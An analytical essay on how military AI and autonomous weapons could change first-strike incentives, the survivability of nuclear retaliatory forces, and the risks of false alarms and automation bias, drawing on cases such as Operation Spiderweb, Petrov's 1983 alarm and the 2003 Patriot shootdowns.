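If a country would suffer 100 units of harm from being struck first, 80 from striking first, and none if neither side attacks, it should attack only if it is more than 80% sure that an attack is coming. If new weapons let it destroy more of the rival's forces in the first hour, fewer are left to hit back. If that reduces the harm from striking first to 40, the threshold falls to 40%. The country's leaders want war no more than before, but much weaker evidence of an attack now makes striking the better choice.

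The threshold also falls if being struck first would do more damage. Ellsberg's example was an American proposal to put unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe. A surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to American retaliation, but they would have done great damage in an American first strike. The Soviet Union's L1 would have hardly changed, while its L2 would have risen. If L1 stayed at 80 and L2 went from 100 to 160, the threshold would drop from 80% to 50%. Thousands of long-range drones in a few warehouses near a border would lower a rival's threshold in the same way today.

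Autonomy can also raise the threshold for striking first. If a country spreads its drones over hundreds of sites, and they can still find their targets after their headquarters is destroyed, hitting that country first would prevent very little retaliation. If L1 rose to 95, the rival would have to be 95% sure of an attack before striking. Speed therefore does much less harm when both sides' forces are hard to destroy. A slow weapon aimed at a crowded airfield may create more pressure to act first than a fast one aimed at scattered trucks.

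In the basic model of *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), fear does not feed on itself between two opponents who calculate rationally, although the burglar story suggests that it would. The model predicts either no deliberate attack or a certain one. Suppose both countries have a threshold of 40% for striking first, and both know there is a 20% chance that the other will attack for some reason unrelated to fear, such as a rogue commander. Neither has reason to strike, and each knows this about the other, so fear does not raise the chance of attack above 20%. If the chance that one country would attack for such an unrelated reason rose to 41%, its rival would strike, and the first country would foresee this and strike too.

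Fear multiplies when it makes mistakes more likely. A worried government can set its warning system to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which lowers the risk of missing an attack but raises the risk of responding to one that isn't there. The rival sees this and does the same. In a simplified version of Schelling's algebra, each side has a 2% chance of attacking by mistake, plus half the chance it thinks the other has of attacking. Both end up at 4%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, because it has little time to check an alarm, both end up at 20%. This is the strongest theoretical reason to worry about speed, since shorter warning would push each side to react more strongly to the other.

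Ellsberg said of his own framework that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions". The threshold leaves out the losses a government may suffer even if peace holds. A government that expects to be humiliated in a crisis, or to lose an island without a fight, has less reason to wait. If that loss is 20, the threshold becomes (L1 − 20)/(L2 − 20). With L1 at 40 and L2 at 100, it falls from 40% to 25%. The model also represents a government as one person with two options. Real governments argue internally, misjudge both losses, and can disperse their ships, put forces on alert or wait an hour for better information.

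Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that an advantage from striking first causes war by itself only when it is larger than the costs of fighting, which is rare. Otherwise, both sides can do better by negotiating. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives each side between 30 and 70. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning to 60%, each expects 40 from going first, and both will accept only deals that give each side between 40 and 60. Above 70%, no deal is better for both than attacking first. A smaller advantage does not cause war by itself, but it narrows the range of deals that could prevent one.

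### A naval crisis in minutes

Suppose country A has warships 150 kilometres off the coast of country B, which has attack drones that fly at 500 kilometres an hour. A's admiral needs 15 minutes to explain the situation to the government and get an answer. The table compares three versions of the same attack, using invented but plausible times.

| Minutes | Neither side uses AI | A uses AI to detect launches | Both sides use AI |
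|---|---|---|---|
| Drones' flight to the ships | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| A notices and identifies the launch | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| The report reaches the admiral | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Time left before impact | 7 | 16 | 4 |

Suppose an admiral has 15 minutes to respond to a launch. If an analyst watching several video feeds takes eight minutes to notice and identify it, the admiral has seven minutes left, which is too little time to consult the government. If software flags the launch within a minute, the admiral has just enough time to call the government.

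In the third case, B's drones no longer need pilots or a radio link, so B keeps them circling 50 kilometres from the ships, a six-minute flight away. A's software works as well as before, but the admiral has only four minutes, fewer than when neither side used AI. B's software may also have cut the time needed to find the ships and assign drones to them from two hours to ten minutes. A might once have noticed those preparations and used the two hours to telephone B's government.

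Another 100 kilometres between the drones and the ships would add 12 minutes and make the call possible again. But a warship moving at 55 kilometres an hour would need almost two hours to cover that distance, and the drones could follow it. A would have to move its ships before the crisis became acute, and might worry that withdrawing then would look weak.

The four minutes limit how long the admiral has to defend the ships, but not necessarily how long A's government has to decide whether to attack B. The crews can shoot at the drones without permission from the capital, and if A has other forces that B cannot quickly destroy, its government can take a day to choose a response. The government faces pressure to act quickly only if the ships carry weapons that A cannot do without, or if it expects the attack on them to be the start of a much larger one. Likewise, if B's drones are exposed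 enough for A's ships to destroy, B's commander has a reason to use them before they are lost.

### Could there be a "flash war"?

A flash war would be a war that automated weapons start or widen faster than people can intervene. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre warned that battlefields have no equivalent of the automatic circuit breakers that markets use in such moments.

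The crash began on a day when prices were already falling. A fund manager used a program to sell E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program sold about 35,000 of them in 13 minutes, according to regulators cited in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Buyers became scarce. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, said the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices began to rise even though the program kept selling for several more minutes.

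The 2010 flash crash is a weaker example of machines triggering one another than people often assume. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's own trading records, found that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* nevertheless attributes the crash to these programs. In the regulators' account, it began with one huge sale that a person had ordered. The closest military equivalent would be a deliberate move, such as a large missile test near a rival's fleet, whose effects automated systems on both sides then made worse.

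Altmann and Sauer give a purer example of a runaway interaction, from 2011. Two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million on Amazon. This took weeks, so the sellers had plenty of time to step in, but for a long while neither did. A runaway interaction can therefore happen slowly if nobody is watching.

In some ways, war would be worse than the market. An exchange can pause all trading because everyone trades under its rules, and it can cancel trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile militaries have no shared authority that can pause them, and the sinking of a ship can't be undone. A commander who paused alone might lose, so each side has a reason to keep its weapons running.

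But the comparison with automated trading is misleading because war has physical limits. A trading program can place another order almost instantly and at almost no cost. A one-way drone can attack only once, so a swarm of 200 is gone once it has attacked a rival's ships. To continue the fight, crews have to fuel and launch more drones, ships have to move and somebody has to choose new targets. Each of these steps takes time, during which a government can order its forces to stop. Two swarms could destroy each other by mistake in minutes, but the fighting could not become a war between major powers that quickly unless leaders had already authorised much larger attacks. The range of attacks that leaders authorise in advance therefore matters more than how fast the swarms react.

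### Why governments may still wait

Horowitz argues that AI can relieve some of the pressure it creates. Software that detects a launch sooner can give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles take away, letting them think carefully rather than make a snap judgment. The naval example supports his argument if only detection improves. The benefit disappears if the same technology also lets the rival keep its weapons closer, and leaders may waste the extra minutes if they accept the software's warning without checking it.

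He also thinks that many of the gloomier predictions assume leaders will act against their own interests. Leaders generally want to control how far a conflict goes, so they have a strong reason not to leave that decision to a machine or a junior officer. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers had agreed in advance that American aircraft would attack any anti-aircraft site in Cuba that shot down a spy plane. Soviet officers then shot one down without Moscow's approval. Kennedy held back the planned attack, and the crisis ended the next day. If a machine had been carrying out the plan, he might not have had the chance to stop it.

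Eisenhower's orders show that leaders don't always guard their control so closely. He delegated because he feared that an attack would leave nobody able to respond. Horowitz similarly expects governments to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they could retaliate. If the same is true of conventional forces, governments whose ships and airbases are easiest to destroy will be the most likely to delegate.

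Pre-emptive wars, in which a country attacks because it believes its enemy is about to, have been rare, which is also some reason for calm. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the American political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher best estimate, 29% of 79 major wars since Napoleon. But this count includes preventive wars, in which a country attacks because it expects its rival to grow stronger over the years. The two counts are compatible if most of the wars in that 29% were preventive. In that case, fear of decline in an arms competition may lead to war more often than time pressure during a crisis.

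Reiter's finding is good evidence that leaders seldom attack because they fear an imminent strike. It is weaker evidence that they can safely ignore the danger, because in two of his three cases, major powers fought each other and millions of people died. His count also leaves out crises in which leaders felt the pressure and resisted it, and all his cases predate weapons that can select their own targets.

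Israel's own record suggests why governments often resist the pressure to act first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, its government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. Israel had gained enormously by striking first in 1967, but Prime Minister Golda Meir decided to wait, largely because she feared losing American support if Israel appeared to have started the war. In the model's terms, L1 includes the allies a country loses by attacking first, and a faster weapon does not reduce that loss. Autonomous weapons might still reduce it if a government thought it could blame the first shot on a malfunction.

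## Whether AI puts nuclear retaliation at risk

A nuclear power most needs to protect the forces it would use to retaliate. For decades, putting missiles on trucks that can move and submarines that can hide has made it very hard to destroy all of these forces in a surprise attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) warned that an arsenal that could survive an attack today may become vulnerable later.

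AI could make a country's nuclear retaliatory forces vulnerable by helping an attacker find the trucks and submarines that carry its missiles. Software would combine satellite images, radar, drone video and underwater sound to locate them, and accurate weapons would then destroy them before they could get away. A government that feared such an attack might keep its missiles ready to fire at short notice or fire them early in a crisis. The fear could therefore be dangerous even if nobody attempted the attack. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, wrote in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that losing secure retaliatory forces could create "dangerous escalatory pressures".

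Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that whether AI puts nuclear retaliation at risk matters more for global security than anything AI does for economies or conventional forces. They argued that even a country with far better AI cannot dominate a rival that can still retaliate.

The United States, China and Russia are already using the hunt for mobile missiles to test adding AI to their targeting, according to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). AI makes less difference to missiles in underground silos, since silos do not move and rivals can photograph them from space.

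### Finding and hitting a missile truck

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to pick it out from other vehicles, track it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it drives away. AI helps most with the first two tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes drones that could watch launchers for long periods and software that could merge data from many sensors fast enough to follow a launcher almost in real time.

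Past hunts for mobile missile launchers have gone badly. In 1991, coalition aircraft spent weeks looking for Iraq's Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but the American air campaign of 2026 did not stop Iran's attacks, even with targeting software. This is weak evidence that launchers are still hard to find, because Iran may have used drones or newly built weapons.

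Satellites are the obvious way to watch a country as large as China or Russia. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated satellites that track mobile missile launchers by radar, which works at night and through cloud. The system needed 50 or more satellites and would cost a few hundred billion dollars, but cheap countermeasures could defeat it. For example, radar that picks out moving objects can lose a truck that stops, and no satellite can see into a tunnel. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald adds that other researchers underestimate the difficulty because they assume that launcher crews will operate carelessly.

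In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missile launchers if China took fairly simple precautions. But he thought their survival was still not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large that the United States could attack the launchers without knowing exactly where they were.

The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher depends heavily on how soon they arrive after it was last sighted. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If the warheads arrive 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, and the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover it. If they arrive after ten minutes, five might be enough. Hills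 and a lack of roads would reduce both numbers.

A drone already circling nearby could avoid this problem by following the launcher as it moves. This is the most plausible way for AI-enabled weapons to threaten mobile missiles, since terminal guidance works without a radio link. But the attacker would need drones near every launcher at the same time, often deep inside defended airspace. Once the first few launchers exploded, the other crews would know they were under attack. Horowitz concludes that so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

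### Finding a submarine

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what AI can and cannot do to help detect submarines.

He starts with false alarms. Detection software has to decide whether each sound comes from a submarine or from the sea. Making it more sensitive means it misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. If it makes a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000, it raises ten false alarms an hour, and somebody has to check each one. Better software can improve the trade-off but cannot remove it. In published tests, neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI, still do worse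 when the target is faint against the background noise.

Stefanick then considers a hypothetical search that is unrealistically easy for the attacker. Five missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each, roughly the size of France. The attacker knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each area. They detect anything within ten kilometres, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance. At ten kilometres an hour, each pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour, so sweeping its area once takes 63 days.

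If the missile submarines stay still, the attacker finds all five in 60 days. If they move even slowly, they can move into water that the searchers have already checked, and the chance of finding all five in 60 days falls to about 10%. After about 180 days, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding any particular submarine and a 77% chance (0.95 to the fifth power) of finding all five.

The attacker would do better to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port. A small underwater drone doing this would run out of power and have to hand over to another. Stefanick assumes, generously, that drones can signal to each other over ten kilometres without giving themselves away. Because the submarine could go anywhere, the attacker would need a drone every ten kilometres across 10 million square kilometres of ocean, or about 100,000 drones. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce that number,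 but if the drones could signal secretly over 100 kilometres, the same area would need only about 1,000.

AI can also help the side hiding its submarines. A navy can place microphones in its home waters, record the background noise for years and train its software on the recordings. It can also use underwater loudspeakers playing submarine recordings as decoys, and AI can generate more varied recordings for them.

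Stefanick expects American missile submarines to remain "essentially invulnerable" at sea for the next 20 years and beyond. They can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese missile submarines stay closer to home, where aircraft, mines and other submarines can protect them, but American attack submarines can wait near their ports. In 2022 the United States had about 50 attack submarines to cover both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In a war over Taiwan, it would also need them to sink invading ships and protect aircraft carriers, which would leave fewer to follow missile submarines.

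### Could faster research change this?

In *The end of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) reviews a set of studies on new technology and nuclear forces, including Stefanick's, and judges that American prospects for limiting damage by destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons first are "poor and declining". His judgement carries weight because the studies cover mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defences separately. But it rests partly on Stefanick's work, so the two assessments are not independent.

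Both were writing in early 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that by July 2026 leading technologists were warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he suggests that AI could speed up the design of the weapons and sensors needed for such a strike. If he is right, a 20-year forecast that assumes research continues at its ordinary pace might hold for far fewer years.

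Even if AI sped up the design of systems for finding submarines, a country would still have to build the satellites or scatter thousands of sensors across an ocean. A rival would probably notice and respond, and it could also use AI to design countermeasures. An attack that needs no visible preparation is a greater worry. For example, an attacker who exploited a hidden flaw in the computers that carry launch orders might not need to find the launchers.

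### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others. On average, ten survive. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
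| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a rival has 100 launchers, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each one would be doing very well by the standards of ordinary war, but would still face retaliation from about ten. Even at 99%, at least one launcher is more likely than not to survive. The last few percentage points matter more than all the earlier ones because a single nuclear missile can destroy the centre of a city.

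The last few percentage points of reliability are the hardest to gain. If an attacker has a 95% chance of knowing where a launcher is, a 95% chance of reaching it before it moves and a 95% chance that the weapon works, the overall chance of destroying it is about 86%. Reaching 99% overall would take about 99.7% at each step. Firing two weapons at each launcher helps if one fails, but both will miss if the position is wrong.

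Missile defences make the number of surviving launchers more important. If a defence has a 50% chance of stopping each missile, and ten launchers survive with one missile each, the chance of stopping all ten missiles is about 0.1%. If only one launcher survives, the chance is 50%. This is why Chinese analysts worry about American surveillance and missile defence together.

The table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which is seldom true. A shared weakness can help either side. Suppose the attacker expects a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a 10% risk that a new decoy fools the recognition software everywhere and reduces that chance to 50%. The attacker planned for one surviving launcher but has a one-in-ten chance of facing about 50.

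Now suppose all 100 launchers get their orders through one radio network, and the attacker has a 90% chance of shutting it down. If the attempt works, none of the launchers can fire in time, and if it fails, all of them can. An average of ten can still retaliate, as in the first row of the table, but the chance that none can is 90% instead of 0.003%. The average number of survivors is therefore weak evidence that a country can retaliate, unless its forces fail for different reasons. Major powers keep several kinds of nuclear weapon partly to avoid depending on a single network, hiding place or type of missile.

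Stefanick's submarine figures depend on the same assumption. If the five submarines were quieter than the attacker expected, all five would be harder to find. Halving the detection range to five kilometres would cut the chance of finding all five within 180 days from 77% to a little over a quarter.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack Russia's long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of prefabricated wooden cabins. Lorry drivers who knew nothing about the plan delivered the cabins near the bases (Breaking Defense, 2025). The roofs opened on a signal and the drones took off. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports attacks on four bases.

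AI seems to have helped Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web in two ways. Ukraine reportedly trained recognition software on old Russian aircraft in a museum so that the drones would aim for the aircraft's weak spots, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists, kept drones on course after they lost their signal, though it can follow a planned route without machine learning.

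Analysts disagree about whether pilots steered the drones on their final approach. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* considered it highly likely that nobody steered them by hand at the bases, partly because Ukraine probably had no operators nearby. Janes thought remote pilots probably took over for the final attack. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025) quotes Ukraine's security service as saying it had combined AI with "manual operator intervention", which fits Janes' account better, though some drones may have finished the attack alone. In either case, the surprise came from the lorries, and AI made the drones more reliable once they were in the air.

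Estimates of the damage differ widely. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused over $7 billion in damage. Its security service said that many of the aircraft were beyond repair and others would need long repairs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. Many early reports gave a figure of about 40, but Breaking Defense got it from a contact linked to the Ukrainian security service, so its repetition does not confirm it. Satellite images from the following days showed about a dozen wrecks, which supports the American estimate for aircraft destroyed. Ukraine's count of aircraft hit could still be right, because a drone can damage a bomber in ways that satellite images don't show.

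Bombers on an airfield are the easiest nuclear forces to destroy. They stand in the open at bases that anyone can find on a satellite image, and they are large, thin-skinned and often full of fuel, so a small explosive can ruin one. A missile truck can leave its base and hide, and a submarine at sea is out of reach of small flying drones. Smuggled drones could still threaten trucks in their garages or submarines in port, which is a good reason to keep some trucks and submarines away from base at all times.

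Russia answered with large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, not with nuclear weapons, though its nuclear doctrine might have allowed a stronger response. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, note in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that Russia revised the doctrine in 2024 to put more emphasis on attacks from the air and to mention drones explicitly.

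Russia's restraint suggests that an attack on nuclear forces does not always lead to nuclear war. But most of Russia's long-range nuclear warheads are on land-based and submarine-based missiles, which the attack did not hit, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If American drones had hit the same bases, Russian leaders would have had far more reason to fear that a disarming strike had begun.

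### When conventional and nuclear forces share a base

Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack the bombers, since Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Many other nuclear forces also have a conventional role. SIPRI cites Russia's Iskander launcher, which can fire nuclear or conventional missiles, and America's early-warning satellites, which detect both.

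Using AI to find missile launchers creates a risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act escalates a conflict unintentionally. Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and American officers use targeting software to find missile launchers that threaten Guam. The software lists launchers for China's DF-26, a missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. Neither a person nor a program can tell from the air which warhead a missile is carrying. American forces destroy 30 launchers to protect an airbase, and China's leaders see that they are losing part of their nuclear force.

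AI makes this more likely by letting an attacker find and hit more launchers in a day. A slower campaign would give Chinese leaders more time to work out what the Americans were trying to do, and Washington more time to notice their alarm. Autonomous drones would add to the problem, because a drone programmed to attack any missile launcher in an area would keep doing so even if the war became more dangerous.

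Submarines create the same problem, because an American crew hunting Chinese attack submarines may come across a missile submarine or follow one by mistake. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned that conventional forces, including uncrewed ones, could threaten China's missile submarines and put pressure on China to weaken its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If China did so, its rivals might hunt the submarines even harder.

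Shared command links may be more dangerous than shared launchers, because damage to one link can affect many weapons. If a communications satellite carries both conventional and nuclear orders, an attack meant only to disrupt an army's orders could also cut the victim off from part of its nuclear force, without the victim knowing why. A similar risk arose during India's conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, when Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan airbase, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Kimball counts India's strikes that month as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, and a ceasefire began the same day as the Nur Khan strike, but India could not have been certain how Pakistan would interpret it.

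### What a threatened government might do

A country that fears for its nuclear forces can build more launchers, hide them better or move them more often. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Adding launchers may worsen an arms race, but it also makes a disarming strike harder. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, so both countries are also free to build more.

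Another response is launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. An attacker then can't count on destroying the missiles on the ground, but a false warning could start a nuclear war. According to SIPRI, the United States and Russia keep some forces ready to launch within minutes, while France has no such policy. China and India have usually stored their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. The Pentagon says China is now moving towards launch on warning for part of its force.

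Launch on warning would be little help against the kind of attack Ukraine carried out. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of large rockets, so they would miss small drones taking off from a lorry a few kilometres from a base. A government that feared smuggled drones would do better to guard its bases and scatter its launchers. It might also allow local commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital, which would be much more dangerous.

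The phrase "use them or lose them" overstates a country's reason to fire first when its nuclear launchers are vulnerable. If China attacked the United States because it feared for its launchers, American submarines would survive and retaliate, so China would turn a possible disaster into a certain one. Leaders would be seriously tempted to fire first only if they believed that an attack had begun or was about to, because the missiles they expected to lose would then have no other use. They could mistake a conventional attack on launchers shared by nuclear and conventional missiles for the start of a nuclear attack.

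### Which countries will take risks with AI

Horowitz expects nuclear powers that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, because they gain little from giving it a dangerous role in their nuclear forces, such as automating early warning. A government that fears a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate may accept a higher chance of an accident in return for a faster response. He presents this as a prediction, since countries have hardly begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems.

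The United States fits Horowitz's argument well. In 2022 it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted the B-21, then in development, to carry a crew, particularly for nuclear missions. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. This only partly contradicts Horowitz, because software that summarises intelligence for an officer is much less risky than software that replaces the officer.

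Russia fits this pattern less well. It has a large and varied arsenal, so it should be confident it could retaliate and cautious about automation. Yet it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could operate without a crew. Horowitz attributes this to Russia feeling weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so relying more on nuclear weapons. That is reasonable, but it means confidence in retaliation does not by itself explain Russia's behaviour.

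Horowitz does not apply his argument to China in detail. China has had more reason than Russia or the United States to doubt that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists feared an American first strike could destroy all of them. Horowitz's argument therefore implies that China would take more risks, and its move towards launch on warning fits. But in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no means of verification, so it is weak evidence of what China does in private. China may also be growing more confident that its forces would survive as its arsenal expands.

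Horowitz expects automation to tempt Pakistan and North Korea most. Both have small arsenals, and SIPRI likewise thinks AI threatens small forces far more than large ones. Pakistan also has very little time to react, because Indian missiles could arrive within minutes. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law does not specify that a machine would launch the strike. Public evidence does not show that either country has given AI such a role.

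These cases also fit another explanation that Horowitz discusses, which is that dictators often distrust their own officers and may prefer machines that will not disobey. North Korea is a dictatorship and its arsenal is poorly protected against a first strike, so either factor could explain a decision to automate. A democracy with a vulnerable arsenal, or a dictatorship with a very secure one, would be a better test. Russia comes closest to the second, and its interest in Poseidon suggests that the type of government may matter too.

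Confidence also depends on what rivals appear able to do. Horowitz expects people to overrate new technology early on, which could lead both attacker and defender to believe that the attacker can find every launcher. An American programme to track Chinese launchers could therefore push China towards riskier uses of AI even if the programme never worked, as long as Chinese planners thought it might.

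## False alarms, misread signals and machine advice

A government that fears for its nuclear forces is more likely to act on an alarm before checking it. AI could contribute in four ways to a war that nobody wanted. A sensor or program may report an attack that is not happening. An officer may accept a false report despite good reasons to doubt it. A weapon may fire by accident, and a rival may believe the attack was deliberate. Or a government may ask a program for advice and get a recommendation to escalate, even though the program had accurate information.

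These failures need different remedies. A better sensor reduces false reports, but it doesn't help a government persuade a rival that a missile launch was a mistake. Training officers to question their software may also lead them to ignore it when it is right.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack has begun is only about 1%.

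Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one real attack on average, and the system would almost certainly detect it. The system would also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one in 101 alarms would be real. The table shows how this result changes under different assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is right |
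|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Severe crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

Raising detection from 99% to 100% would barely change the first result, because the problem is false alarms, not missed attacks. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, so an officer has more reason to believe an alarm. But it also makes false alarms more common, as rivals move their forces and nervous governments tell crews to report weaker signs. The officer on duty can't easily tell whether the 91% or the 9% applies.

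A second warning system helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent systems were each as good as the one in the original example, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so a joint alarm would be right about 99% of the time. If one in ten of the first system's false alarms also set off the second, a joint alarm would be right only about 9% of the time.

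AI could create this kind of shared weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that developers would have to train early-warning software on simulated data because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. Two programs trained on similar simulations could make the same mistake. Without that record, nobody can properly measure how reliably the software would detect a real attack either.

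### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov later said he had doubted the alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve hundreds. His reasoning was sound. If only one real attack in 100 began with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms showed a small number, the 1% chance from the original example would fall to about 0.01%.

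Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, although Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could have checked his report against ground radar. But they might also have been ready to believe the report, because relations with Washington were very bad and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

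Oko did not use machine learning, and software trained on years of cloud reflections might have avoided this error. Horowitz worries more about what governments would do with a system that seemed better. They might employ fewer watch officers or remove them altogether, and any who remained might be less willing to overrule the system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friends from enemies made errors, and the army's established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

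Here too, even a low error rate can lead to mistakes when there are many flights. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions during the invasion, while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground. If software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for an incoming missile, it would make two such mistakes in 40,000 flights.

A Patriot crew had much less freedom to doubt the machine than Petrov did. The crew had seconds to decide, and waiting could get them killed if the missile on their screen was real. If Petrov had been wrong to doubt the alarm, his government would have lost some warning time, but it could still have retaliated with submarines or surviving missiles.

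Giving people more control does not always help. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### How often people follow bad advice

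Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, is hard to study in war because investigators see mainly the cases that ended badly. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then got advice, randomly correct or incorrect, from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer.

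People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

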